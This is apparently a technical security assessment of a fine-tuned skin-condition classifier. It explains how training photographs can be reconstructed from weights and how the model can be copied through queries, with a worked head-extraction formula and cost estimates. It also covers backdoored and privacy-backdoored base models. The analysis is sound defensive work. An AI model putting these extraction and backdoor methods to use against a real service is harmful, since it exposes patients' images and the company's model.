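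For most of these results, the researchers used the real training features to choose which candidates to invert into images. An attacker can't do that, and inverting 25,000 candidates would take one graphics card about 17 months. But good candidates from repeated searches tend to resemble each other, so Oz and colleagues sorted 25,000 candidates from a DINO product into 1,000 clusters, averaged each of the 45 largest, and inverted only those averages. This takes less than a day, and it still produced recognisable training images.

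The attack worked poorly on linear heads. In a linear layer, the gradient of a class score with respect to that class's weights is the feature list, so by the balance equation each row of W is a weighted sum of training features. The attacker would have to separate 5,000 photographs from ten sums. A hidden layer reveals more because each of its units responds to a different subset of the images, which gives the attacker 500 more sums.

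Convolutional bases were harder to invert, and the first stage works much worse if the company trained the head without weight decay. Reconstruction didn't require extreme overtraining. In one test, the number of good reconstructions levelled off after about 2,000 training steps, while accuracy on new images was still improving at 10,000.

### From 100 images to 5,000

Each training image adds 769 unknowns to the search: its 768 features and its λ. The skin service's linear head has 7,690 numbers, as many as the unknowns for ten images. A head with 500 hidden units has about 389,000 weights, enough for about 506 images. Oz and colleagues found that they could recover a larger share of images when the ratio of weights to unknowns was higher. They tested up to 2,000 images and expected the attack to work on more.

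*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025) supports a similar count with theory and experiments. It finds that recovering a whole training set becomes possible once the number of weights is well above d × n, where d is the number of values per example and n is the number of examples. For 5,000 lists of 768 features, that threshold is 3.84 million, about ten times the number of weights in the larger head. Applying this result to the skin service is an extrapolation, because the paper's image experiments used at most 100 pictures and its attacker also knew the last layer's starting weights.

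Falling below the threshold doesn't protect every patient. Iurada and colleagues suspect that the whole training set can't be recovered in that case, but note that models tend to memorise unusual examples. They also cite earlier work showing that someone who holds every other training image, as an insider might, can recover the missing one from a linear model.

Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't shown that the attack scales to 5,000 images. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes reconstruction from weights as limited to a few thousand examples and mostly to simple networks. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) illustrates its method with 100 data points.

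An outsider also has trouble knowing whether a reconstruction is real. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that many false training sets can satisfy the balance equation just as well as the true one. For example, the attacker can often replace one point with two points on opposite sides of it and still satisfy the equation. In their experiments, searches with nearly identical final errors produced reconstructions of very different quality. The search worked only when the attacker already had a good idea of the data's range.

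That requirement may protect the skin service less than it seems to, because an attacker with the public base model can compute the features of public skin photographs and start the search from those features. This is an inference, because Refael and colleagues tested small networks trained directly on images or synthetic data.

The company has the original training images, so it can check whether a reconstruction matches one. Oz and colleagues counted a reconstruction as good if its features had a cosine similarity above 0.75 with those of a training image. Photographs of two different moles might pass that test, so the company should also compare each reconstruction with 5,000 similar photographs it didn't train on. If the closest match is one of these as often as it is a training image, the attack is producing plausible moles rather than recovering patients' photographs.

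### After adapters and full fine-tuning

Oz and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, did, using the fact that an attacker may know the weights both before and after training. Their method, SimuDy, starts with a set of noise images and trains the original network on them. It then adjusts the images until this imitation training moves the weights in the same direction as the real training did. If θ₀ is the starting weights, θ_f the real final weights and θ̂_f the imitation's final weights, the method minimises

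$$-\cos(\theta_f - \theta_0,\; \hat\theta_f - \theta_0) + \alpha \, \mathrm{TV}(\hat X)$$

TV measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ in the made-up images X̂, and α sets how strongly the search favours smooth pictures.

Using a method called SimuDy, Tian and colleagues report recovering about 80 of the 120 CIFAR-10 pictures used to fine-tune a ResNet-18. That count seems generous, because the average structural similarity between recovered and real images was 0.12, where 1 means identical, and earlier studies of CIFAR-10 required 0.4 for a good match. With 20 training images, the average was 0.31. On 50 images, SimuDy scored 0.20, still much better than the 0.08 scored by an earlier method from Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), described in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*. SimuDy also recovered ten full-sized photographs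 from a vision transformer.

SimuDy has to keep the whole simulated training run in memory, which took 4.3 gigabytes for 20 CIFAR-10 pictures and 22.3 gigabytes for 120. At that rate, 5,000 pictures would need about 900 gigabytes, and skin photographs at 224 by 224 pixels have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 pictures. An attacker would also have to guess the new head's random starting weights, whereas the researchers had saved theirs.

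The number of weights alone doesn't show whether a larger attack could ever work. The 5,000 photographs contain about 750 million colour values, nearly nine times the number of weights in the product's network. But compressed to 20 kilobytes each, the photographs would take up only 100 megabytes, less than the network's 344 megabytes.

The evidence on adapters comes from a different kind of attack, which uses the gradients that participants in federated learning share during training. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that such an attack on a vision transformer with LoRA recovered low-resolution images but failed on high-resolution ones. Recovery should be harder for an attacker who has only the finished adapter, which combines the effects of many training steps. *MineGrad* (2026) shows that tampering with the base model and the adapter can expose the training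 data, a risk that falls under planted flaws.

*Model Inversion Robustness* (2024) found that freezing layers and training fewer weights on private faces reduced how much an attacker could recover of the images typical of a class. This suggests that it matters how many layers are fine-tuned, but the result doesn't measure the recovery of individual training images.

### The skin service in three versions

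An attacker who can only send queries can't run the first stage, because it requires θ. They could run the second stage, but they have no patient's features to put into it. They can still make a typical image of each class. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) covers a different type of model, which bases its answers on similarity to stored training examples, so we can only guess whether its result applies to the skin service. However, an attacker who recovers the head through queries is in the same position as one who stole it.

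If the head file leaks and the base is frozen, the first stage of the attack will probably fail against a single linear layer, as it did in Oz's experiments. If the head has 500 hidden units, the attacker can run both stages and could plausibly recover a few borderline or unusual photographs out of 5,000, though this is inferred from smaller tests. An early version of the product trained on 100 photographs would fall within the range where the attack has worked. The second stage would probably produce poorer pictures with DINOv2 than with DINO, and the experiments didn't include DINOv3.

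If the company fully fine-tunes the model and puts all its weights on customers' devices, an attacker can download the public starting weights and try to reconstruct the training images with SimuDy. SimuDy has worked in experiments on about a hundred tiny images or ten larger ones. Its memory use and falling reconstruction quality suggest that it would fail on 5,000, but a more efficient method might succeed.

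The attacker could also try Oz's method on the fully fine-tuned product. If the company used weight decay and trained for long enough, the balance equation still holds for the head's weights, with the product's own features in place of the public ones. The attacker has the whole network, so they could invert those features too. A linear head would still be an obstacle. Neither Oz nor Tian tested this attack.

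### When the service returns features

An attacker can skip the first stage if the service returns features. The person at risk is then usually a user, because someone might steal the features of their photograph from a log or a customer's database. If the company also keeps the features of its training images in a search index, a thief could recover likenesses of those images without attacking the weights.

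When only the head is tuned, the thief can use the public base to reconstruct images from their features. *Readout Representation* (2025) did this with the largest DINOv2 model, even after altering the features, but its method often produced a single flat colour with CLIP. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) fed real DINOv2 features into a trained image generator and got pictures with a structural similarity of 0.48 to the originals and a typical pixel error of about 14% of the full range. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) recovered images from SigLIP and SigLIP2, two relatives of CLIP, using a whole grid of features per image. A service that returns only one list of 768 numbers per image reveals less detail.

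A recovered picture can do harm even if it isn't an exact copy. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) cites attacks on face recognition in which over 90% of faces recovered from stolen features could pass as the real person. *DiffMI* (2025) notes that many commercial face recognition services expose features or similarity scores to their customers.

Full fine-tuning would make inversion with the public base model less accurate, but the attacker may not need that model. The 2024 survey *Model Inversion Attacks* describes networks that learn to turn features directly into images. An attacker could send public skin photographs to the service, collect the features it returns, and train such a network on the pairs. This should work at any tuning depth, though its performance on skin photographs is untested.

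The company can try both methods on photographs from volunteers, using features exactly as the service returns them. Someone who hasn't already seen the results should then try to match each reconstruction to its original among a set of similar photographs. They should also check whether scars, tattoos or parts of a face are recognisable, since those could identify a patient even when the mole is blurred.

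## Estimating what it costs to copy the product

A competitor can copy the skin service without the patients' photographs by collecting its answers, as any customer can, and building a model that gives the same ones. The number of answers they need depends mainly on how much each one reveals and on whether they can compute the product's features themselves. If the company froze the base model and the service returns full probabilities, the competitor can calculate the head directly, without training anything.

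### Solving for the head

Suppose the head is a single linear layer, so class k has the score w_k · f(x) + b_k, where w_k is the row of W for that class. Softmax divides each e^{z_k} by the same sum. That sum cancels when the attacker divides one probability by another, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\ln\frac{p_k}{p_1} = (w_k - w_1)\cdot f(x) + (b_k - b_1)$$

The left side comes from the service's answer, and the attacker computes f(x) with the public base. The unknowns are 768 differences in weights and one difference in b, or 769 for each of the nine classes other than class 1. Every query supplies one equation for each of those classes, so 769 suitable queries are enough for all nine. If F is a table with one column per photograph (a 1 followed by its 768 features) and D holds the nine log-ratios for each photograph, the solution is

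$$\tilde{V} = D F^{-1}$$

This gives the attacker 9 × 769 = 6,921 numbers, although the head has 7,690. The other 769 don't affect the answers, because adding the same list of weights to every row of W, and the same number to every entry of b, shifts all ten scores equally, and softmax then returns the same probabilities. The attacker can therefore set the weights and bias for class 1 to zero and still have a head that gives the same answers as the product for every photograph.

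The queries are suitable if no column of F is a weighted sum of the others. Random features would almost always meet this condition, but 769 close-ups of moles may have features that barely vary in some directions, which makes the solution sensitive to tiny errors. Many vision transformers also end with a normalization step that keeps one weighted sum of the features constant, so F has no exact inverse. Neither problem protects the company much, because the attacker can send extra photographs and use least squares to find the head that best fits all the answers. Any combination of weights that can't be determined because of the normalization has no effect on the answers.

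Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, derived this attack and tested it on text classifiers built on BERT, a public language model from Google. BERT-base also produces 768 features. With the base frozen, 769 queries for a two-class task and 1,536 for a three-class task each gave a copy that agreed with the product on every test input. The core of the attack took 20 lines of code, and it worked with ordinary sentences, so the queries looked like normal use. The same algebra applies to images if the attacker resizes and rescales them as the service does.

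### What spoils the calculation

Rounding causes the largest errors for unlikely classes. If the service rounds to two decimal places, a probability of 0.014 becomes 0.01 and its logarithm is off by 0.34. A probability of 0.004 becomes zero, which has no logarithm. With four decimal places, the error for 0.014 is at most about 0.004. An attacker can get usable probabilities for more classes by choosing photographs for which the product spreads probability across many classes, and can average out the remaining errors with more queries. If the rounding errors behave like independent noise, 7,690 queries, ten times the number of unknowns, reduce the typical error in a fitted log-ratio to about a third of the error in a single answer.

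A service that reports only its top three classes gives the attacker two log-ratios per photograph instead of nine. They would then need at least 3,461 queries to get 6,921 equations, and more in practice because rare classes seldom appear in the top three.

Labels give the attacker only inequalities. The answer "melanoma" means that melanoma scored higher than each of the other nine classes, but it doesn't show by how much. The attacker can get closer to an equation by blending two photographs that receive different labels and repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes, because the two classes have equal scores at the point of change. The attacker can't recover the overall scale of the scores from labels, which leaves 6,920 unknowns. With ten halvings for each, the attack would take roughly 70,000 queries. That count is optimistic because it assumes the attacker can find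 enough blends on the border between the right pairs of classes. The copy would match the product's labels but not its probabilities.

If the head has a hidden layer, the log-ratios are no longer linear in the features. A head with 500 hidden units has about 389,000 weights, so at nine numbers per answer the attacker would need at least 43,000 queries, and would then have a much harder problem to solve. Exact recovery can take many more queries. The base stage in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) used 9,437,184 on one block of a small language model, with outputs in double precision. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) recovers multi-layer networks from labels alone, one layer at a time, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) is more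 recent work on the same problem. But algebraic attacks on whole networks usually require the attacker to choose the exact inputs to a layer. Someone attacking the skin service's head can choose only the photographs, not the features the base computes from them.

With adapter tuning or full fine-tuning, the calculation fails for a different reason. The equation still holds for the product's own features, but the attacker can compute only those of the public model. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues fully fine-tuned BERT-base, agreement fell from 100% to 83% on the two-class task, even with 1,821 queries. On the three-class task it fell to 44%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Agreement fell gradually as the step size used to fine-tune the base increased. An attacker may therefore still be able to approximately recover the head if a company fully fine-tunes with very small steps.

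Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tried to repair the attack by first training a copy of the altered base and then solving for the head with the copy's features. This needed no further queries, and when they had thousands of answers it usually improved accuracy, by at most three percentage points. With only about 1,500 answers, training alone usually worked better. On the two-class task with BERT-base, training alone reached 92% agreement, compared with 86% for the combined method. Once a company has changed the base, most of the attacker's success comes from training.

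### Training a copy on the answers

An attacker can train a copy without knowing anything about the product's weights. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz showed how in 2019 with a method called Knockoff Nets, which needs only a large collection of public images. The attacker picks images, at random in the simplest version, sends them to the product and records the answers. They then train a surrogate to give the same answers by minimising

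$$-\sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln q_k(x)$$

averaged over the queried images, where p is the product's answer and q is the surrogate's. If the service returns only labels, p is 1 for the returned class and 0 for the rest. The images needn't belong to any of the product's classes. A photograph of a sofa isn't a skin condition, but the service still has to assign it one, and the choice says something about the head.

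Agreement measures the result. For a product g, a copy ĝ and N test images that the attacker didn't use for training, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{g}(x_i) = g(x_i)\big]$$

Agreement between the copy and the original differs from accuracy, which compares the copy with the correct labels. Two models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 80% of images, if they never err on the same image, and on up to 100%, if they always make the same mistakes. A competitor mostly cares about accuracy, whereas someone who wants to rehearse an attack on the copy needs agreement. Published studies often report only one of the two. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction had tested comparable attacks.

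Raj, Varma and Arora (2024), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, studied products built on public base models. They sent each product 5,000 random photographs from ImageNet and received only labels. For the copy, they trained only the head of a ViT-L/16, a vision transformer with 303 million parameters. The copy agreed with the product on 94.28% of test images when the product was also a ViT-L/16 with only its head trained, in that case to classify CIFAR-10 pictures. Agreement fell to 73.20% when the product was a ResNet-18, a much smaller convolutional network, again with only its head trained.

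Raj and colleagues conclude that products built on strong public models are easier to copy, because attackers can download equally strong ones. That is plausible, but the two products also differed in accuracy: one scored 97.61%, and the other, a ResNet-18, scored 80.74%. The copy of the ResNet-18 was more accurate than the original, at 82.97%, so much of the disagreement between them came from the copy correctly classifying images that the original misclassified.

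In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) found the same effect with 180 combinations of attack settings, each tried on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. Copies reproduced a product's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so copies of more accurate products were more faithful. Raj and colleagues' fully fine-tuned networks fit this explanation. Full fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of three larger ResNets to 97–99%, and their copies' agreement with them rose from 71–78% to 93–94%. At that accuracy, the ResNets were no harder to copy than the transformers.

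The skin service may be less accurate than these CIFAR-10 products. In *Gecko*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for seven skin conditions on a small frozen network, and it was 78.75% accurate. If the skin service does no better, many of its answers will be mistakes that are hard to reproduce in a copy. A copy trained on random photographs may also learn little about moles. Wang and Luan copied a nine-class classifier of tissue images using query images from quite different sources, and the copies were only 37% to 40% accurate. An attacker would do better with public skin photographs, which are easy to collect.

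### Whether deeper tuning makes copying harder

Changing all 86 million weights may not make a company's product harder to copy than training only 7,690. Raj and colleagues tested products of both kinds with the same ViT-L/16 copy and 5,000 label-only queries. The results below are for ViT-B/16, the size the skin service uses.

| Dataset | Tuning | Product accuracy | Copy accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
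| CIFAR-10 | Head-only | 94.12% | 93.79% | 91.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Full | 98.33% | 91.48% | 91.06% |
| Indoor-67 | Head-only | 82.76% | 46.57% | 46.79% |
| Indoor-67 | Full | 86.19% | 52.83% | 53.96% |
| Caltech-256 | Head-only | 87.67% | 57.91% | 54.72% |
| Caltech-256 | Full | 95.14% | 57.57% | 56.98% |

Indoor-67 has 67 types of room and Caltech-256 has 256 kinds of object, so 5,000 queries cover each class far less thoroughly than on CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning did not meaningfully reduce agreement on any of the three datasets, and on Indoor-67 agreement rose by seven points. Across the six base models that Raj and colleagues tuned both ways, agreement rose in 16 of 18 comparisons.

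Some of that rise comes from the products' higher accuracy. Write a for the product's accuracy, r_c for the share of its correct answers that the copy matches, and r_w for the share of its mistakes that the copy matches. Then

$$\text{agreement} = a\,r_c + (1-a)\,r_w$$

If full fine-tuning raised a and left the two shares unchanged, agreement could rise by no more than a did. The increase in a could account for the whole rise in agreement on Caltech-256. On Indoor-67, agreement rose by 7.2 points and accuracy by 3.4, so the copy must also have matched the fully tuned product better for some other reason, such as chance. Raj and colleagues report the same pairing of product and copy twice for ViT-L/16, and the two sets of agreement figures differ by up to two points, which shows the size of chance effects.

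The opposite happened on CIFAR-10. The product's accuracy rose by more than four points but agreement did not rise, so the copy matched a smaller share of the product's correct answers, or of its mistakes, than before. The copy had been almost as accurate as the product and was now nearly seven points less accurate. The accuracy gap also widened on Caltech-256, from 30 points to 38. Full fine-tuning therefore made copying somewhat harder on two of the three datasets for a competitor who wants to match the product's quality.

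The experiment can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning depth, which would require head-only and fully tuned products of equal accuracy. It also omits the attack for which depth matters most, solving for the head's weights. The attacker copied these ViT-B/16 products using a different base and only their labels, and therefore couldn't exploit the fact that a head-only product uses the public model's features unchanged. With the right base and full probabilities, the attacker could have solved for the head. Full fine-tuning prevents that calculation, but a company has no good reason to expect that it also stops someone from training a copy.

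### How much the exact base is worth

Raj and colleagues also copied head-only products with a copy built on the same base, which shows whether an attacker should prefer the right base or simply the largest one available. For ViT-S/16, a transformer a quarter the size of ViT-B/16, the exact base won on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Copy on the exact base, ViT-S/16 | Copy on the larger ViT-L/16 |
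|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.63% | 82.31% |
| Indoor-67 | 58.73% | 49.70% |
| Caltech-256 | 61.23% | 54.22% |

For ViT-B/16, the exact base was also better by five points on Indoor-67 and six on Caltech-256. (Its CIFAR-10 results aren't comparable, because the products in the two tests had different accuracies.) For the four ResNets, however, the larger transformer, ViT-L/16, gave higher agreement than the exact base in eight of 12 comparisons. On Caltech-256, a copy of the ResNet-18 product agreed with it 25% of the time when built on ResNet-18 and 46% when built on ViT-L/16. A weak base may not learn much from 5,000 labels on unrelated photographs, even if its features match the product's. The skin service uses a transformer, so its attacker should expect to gain from knowing the base.

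The gain can be much larger after adapter tuning. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) attacked ViT-B products tuned with LoRA, using 10,000 queries that returned probabilities. They made the query images from the names of the product's classes. A language model wrote varied descriptions of each class, such as a bird of a given species seen from a certain angle, and a public image generator turned them into pictures. Without using any queries, they trained a first copy on pictures labelled with the class named in the description. They then sent the product only pictures for which the copy's prediction had low confidence or didn't match the class in the description.

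| Dataset | Product accuracy | Copy, same base | Copy, different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 88.09% | 73.23% | 50.14% |
| Caltech-256 | 94.47% | 89.30% | 65.01% |
| Indoor-67 | 85.52% | 82.61% | 65.07% |
| Food | 91.07% | 80.57% | 44.53% |
| Flowers | 98.66% | 87.46% | 61.16% |

These figures are accuracies and don't measure how often the copy and the product agree. The paper's "attack success rate" is the copy's accuracy divided by the product's. Its headline figure of 96.60% is for Indoor-67 when both models have the same base, although the abstract's wording suggests that it also holds for different bases. The best result with a different base was 76.09%.

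Using the wrong base lowered the copy's accuracy by 18 to 36 points. Some of that loss probably comes from the quality of the other base, an MAE network trained without labels on a smaller set of images, rather than from the mismatch. The choice of base still mattered more than the choice of attack. On every dataset, the plain Knockoff method with the right base was more accurate than the most sophisticated attack with the wrong one.

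The copies on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256 were also far more accurate than those in Raj's experiments, so agreement of 50% or 60% on such tasks is not an upper limit. Wang and colleagues had twice as many queries, received probabilities and could train an adapter. Removing the probabilities weakened their attack only moderately when it used the right base. Accuracy on bird species fell from 75% to 67% in the version that sends all its pictures rather than selecting some.

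The names of the skin service's classes are also public, so an attacker could generate pictures of melanoma and eczema in the same way. How well that would work depends on whether the generator can produce convincing pictures of skin conditions, which can't be judged from the results on birds and flowers. As an obvious precaution, the attacker could mix the generated pictures with real public ones. Attackers who have neither real images nor a ready-made generator are much worse off. DFME, which trains its own generator while it queries the product, stayed below 3% accuracy on all five datasets with 10,000 queries.

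An attacker who knows the base can train the whole network instead of keeping the base frozen. Wei and colleagues did this to copy a head-only ResNet-50 product that recognised 101 kinds of object, starting from the same public weights. With 6,400 queries that returned probabilities, the copy reached 93.11% accuracy, compared with 94.54% for the product. They also attacked a product of their own design, whose head uses compressed features from several layers of the base. Training the whole copy gave 85.71% accuracy, compared with 83.38% when they froze the known base.

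In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the usual design, with a head on the final features alone, was much easier to copy than the paper's design. Copies of the usual design made with 200 to 5,000 queries were 19 to 27 points more accurate than copies of the paper's design. A head-only skin service would use the usual design.

### Copying a service that returns features

If a skin service trained only the head, any features it returns are those of the public base model, so they contain nothing new to copy. If the company fully fine-tuned the base, an attacker can train a surrogate by minimising the distance between its features and those the service returns.

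The head calculation also works again if the service returns both the features and the probabilities for each photograph. The attacker can put those features into F and solve for a linear head exactly, however the company changed the base. The surrogate then has to imitate only the base, and the attacker can attach the recovered head to it.

Raj and colleagues, citing earlier attacks on image encoders, say services that return features are highly vulnerable. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) measured the computing time needed to copy models that process networks of linked items, such as citations between papers. The original had 128 million parameters and took 56 GPU hours to train. A copy with 11 million parameters learned to reproduce its features in about five minutes on one GPU, or 0.15% of the GPU time. The ratio may not carry over to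 image models, but the reason for the saving does. The attacker only has to match known outputs rather than find useful features from scratch.

### From queries to money

Published prices for this kind of attack come from attacks on language services. *Thieves of Sesame Street* copied BERT-based classifiers and question-answering systems for less than $400 in queries, with the attacker and the victim both starting from public pretrained models. *Stealing part of a production language model* (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. That attack is related to the head calculation, and it worked on commercial services whose internals were secret.

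If the skin service charges one cent per photograph, the exact calculation would cost about $8 with 769 queries, or $15 with twice as many. A trained copy would cost $50 with 5,000 queries or $100 with 10,000, and the label-only search along class boundaries would cost around $700. At one dollar per photograph, which may be closer to what a medical service charges, the same attacks would cost from $769 to about $70,000. The attacker's own computing adds little to the cost of a head-only copy. Adapter tuning or full fine-tuning takes more computing, but far less than training the base model.

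Instead of copying the product, an attacker could pay specialists to label photographs. If they charge $5 per photograph, labels for 5,000 images cost $25,000, plus the cost of obtaining the photographs. Sending 10,000 queries to the service would cost $10,000 at $1 per query but $50,000 at $5 per query, and a copy trained on the answers would also inherit the product's mistakes. Price is therefore a real obstacle to training a copy. It would hardly hinder the exact calculation, which needs 769 queries and would cost under $4,000 even at $5 per query. A limit on the number of queries has the same weakness, since a busy clinic might send that many photographs in a month.

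*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) covers attacks on object detectors and image-to-image systems as well as image classifiers. The outputs of detectors and image-to-image systems contain more numbers than a class label does, so counting queries alone would make copying these systems look cheaper than the amount of information involved suggests.

### What a copy makes possible

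If the base is public and frozen, an attacker with an exact copy of the head has the entire product, and therefore white-box access. They can use the product's real scores to design altered photographs instead of guessing which directions in feature space matter. In the earlier tests on detectors of AI-generated images, attacks that used the detector's own weights succeeded about twice as often as those that used only the base.

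A trained copy is less reliable for this purpose. In 2017, before Knockoff Nets, Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes on a service's answers to make adversarial examples, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). Researchers measure a copy's usefulness for such attacks by its transferability, the share of altered images fooling the copy that also fool the product. High agreement on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee high transferability, because two models can give the same answers and still respond differently to small changes in pixels. Attacking the base model's features directly worked better than nearly all surrogates in Arakelyan's experiments, so an attacker who knows the base has reason to try that too.

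An exact copy also allows membership inference without further queries to the product, because it gives the same probabilities. Someone with 500,000 photographs could test them all after paying for 769 queries, and the company's logs would contain none of the tests. A trained copy should work less well for this, because the patients' photographs were not in its training data and influenced it only through the product's answers to other images.

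For reconstruction, the attacker needs the head's actual weights, but the calculation gives them only up to an unknown shift. The attacker can usually remove the shift by subtracting the average row from the recovered head. This works because the softmax loss doesn't change the average of the ten rows of W, while weight decay steadily shrinks it towards zero. If the company used weight decay for long enough, the result is nearly the weights it stored. Removing the shift doesn't make a linear head any easier to invert, and that difficulty was the main obstacle in Oz's experiments.

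### Measuring agreement for the skin service

The company can run the exact calculation in an afternoon. It would send about 1,600 public skin photographs through the live service, compute their features with the public base, solve for the head, and check how often the copy agrees with the product on patient photographs kept out of training. If agreement is close to 100%, outsiders can copy the product for the price of those queries. The test is worth running on a fully fine-tuned product too, since small training steps may have left its features close to the public ones.

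It should then train copies with, say, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 queries and plot agreement against the number of queries. For each number of queries, it needs one copy built on the exact base model and another built on the strongest public model, because either could be better. It also needs several runs with different random choices to separate real differences from the two-point variation in Raj's results. With 1,000 test photographs and 90% agreement, the margin of error is also about two points.

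The company should measure how often the copy agrees with the product separately for each class, and separately for the product's correct answers and its mistakes. A copy with 90% agreement overall could still miss most melanomas if they are rare in the test set.

A useful baseline is a model trained on public labelled skin photographs without any queries to the service. The copy's improvement over this baseline, in accuracy and in agreement with the product, measures what the attacker gained from the queries. For example, if the baseline already agrees with the product 80% of the time and the copy agrees 85% of the time, the queries added only five percentage points of agreement.

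## Checking the downloaded weights for planted flaws

The attacks described so far work on a base model that nobody has altered. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, also used unaltered weights when they recovered private images from the gradients of vision transformers tuned with LoRA in federated learning. A tampered base contains a flaw that someone planted before the company downloaded it. The company can remove that flaw by getting the genuine weights and fine-tuning again, but this doesn't remove the weaknesses that the genuine weights already have.

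In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked a skin-cancer screening system much like the skin service. They altered some of the weights in the public network it was built on so that it would misjudge one chosen photograph. The attacker needed that photograph and an example of the class they wanted the system to report, but no knowledge of the developer's classifier, training images or tuning method. The attack worked with 73% of the altered networks across a variety of system designs. An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss a flaw that affects only one photograph and its near copies.

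Many other attacks use a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add to any picture. The altered network behaves normally until the trigger appears.

### Why fine-tuning may leave the flaw in place

With head-only tuning, the altered features reach the head exactly as the attacker designed them. Full fine-tuning changes a weight only if the training images give it a reason to. In the simplest kind of training, each step moves a weight w by

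$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where L is the error on the current batch and η is the step size. If w affects the output only when the trigger is present, the derivative is zero for every patient photograph and the weight stays where it was. Weight decay would shrink it, but very little. With a step size of 10⁻⁵ and a decay setting of 0.01, it would shrink by about 0.01% over 1,000 steps.

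In practice, a backdoor is rarely separate from the rest of the network, so training on clean images can change the features that its trigger relies on and destroy it. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) cites a 2019 attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the victim trained every layer instead of freezing some. Full fine-tuning stops some backdoors, but a company can't assume that it stops all of them.

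### Weights that store training images

A planted flaw can also expose the company's data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered base models so that fine-tuning would write individual training examples into the weights. They relied on a basic property of neural networks. Suppose a unit computes h = ReLU(w · x + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When a single input x activates the unit, the training step changes its weights by

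$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \, x$$

Training on an input x changes a unit's weights by a multiple of x. An attacker who knows the weights before and after training can recover x, up to a scale factor, by subtracting one from the other. In a normal network this reveals little, because thousands of images change the same weights and their effects are mixed. Feng and Tramèr designed units that respond to very few images and stop responding once they have stored one, so later training doesn't overwrite it.

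To read the stored images, the attacker needs the product's final weights, which they could get from a phone app. The attack also requires the company to fine-tune the whole network. Feng and Tramèr tested it on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that also produces 768 features but cuts pictures into larger patches than ViT-B/16. After fine-tuning on Caltech 101, they recovered recognisable greyscale photographs. They also recovered near-perfect sentences from BERT.

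The altered transformers were less accurate than clean ones, and a unit that failed to shut off could ruin the model. Feng and Tramèr reduced this risk by using fewer such units than the product had classes, and they reported only training runs in which the model remained useful. For a product with C classes, the chance that a unit shuts off is about 1 − 1/C. The skin service has ten classes, so nine independent units would all shut off in only about 39% of runs, which makes it a less convenient target than a product with 101 classes. A failed run might not protect the company, though, because its engineers could adjust the settings and train again on the same downloaded weights.

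An attacker who can only send queries learns less about the training data. Feng and Tramèr recovered a CIFAR-10 picture from a small, simple network with under 10,000 queries, but not from a transformer. They could still determine with certainty whether the company had trained on a photograph the attacker already had. To do this, the attacker alters the base to reserve one feature for that photograph, and training on it visibly changes the product's answer. The change can occur in the head, so the attack also works when the company freezes the base.

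The same trick, used against training with differential privacy, caused a leak close to the maximum the guarantee allows. Developers sometimes accept a loose guarantee because they expect real leaks to be much smaller, but that expectation isn't safe if they don't trust the supplier of the base model.

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper whose title also begins *Privacy Backdoors*, used an altered base model to strengthen ordinary membership inference. Their attacker chose 1,000 images in advance and later queried the fine-tuned product. When CLIP was fine-tuned on ImageNet, altering the base raised the attack's detection rate for the training images among those 1,000 from 18.8% to 50.3%, at a 1% false-positive rate. The product's accuracy fell only from 74.95% to 74.79%, so the company would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

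### What has followed for adapters

Feng and Tramèr left LoRA and similar methods for later work. Most later work concerns federated learning in which the attacker runs the server. *MineGrad* describes a 2025 attack of this kind on adapters and introduces one for LoRA. The LoRA attack recovered small pictures from a vision transformer with an average LPIPS score of about 0.2. LPIPS measures visible difference, and a score of 0 means identical. But the attacker didn't try to keep the model accurate, and could change the LoRA weights in every round as well as the base weights. The skin company trains privately and shares no gradients, so this attack doesn't apply to it directly.

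Work on language models suggests that the choice of which weights to train affects whether a backdoor works. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a federated language model still works when participants use LoRA on the transformer blocks, but that the layer that stores the data needs ordinary training rather than LoRA for the backdoor to work.

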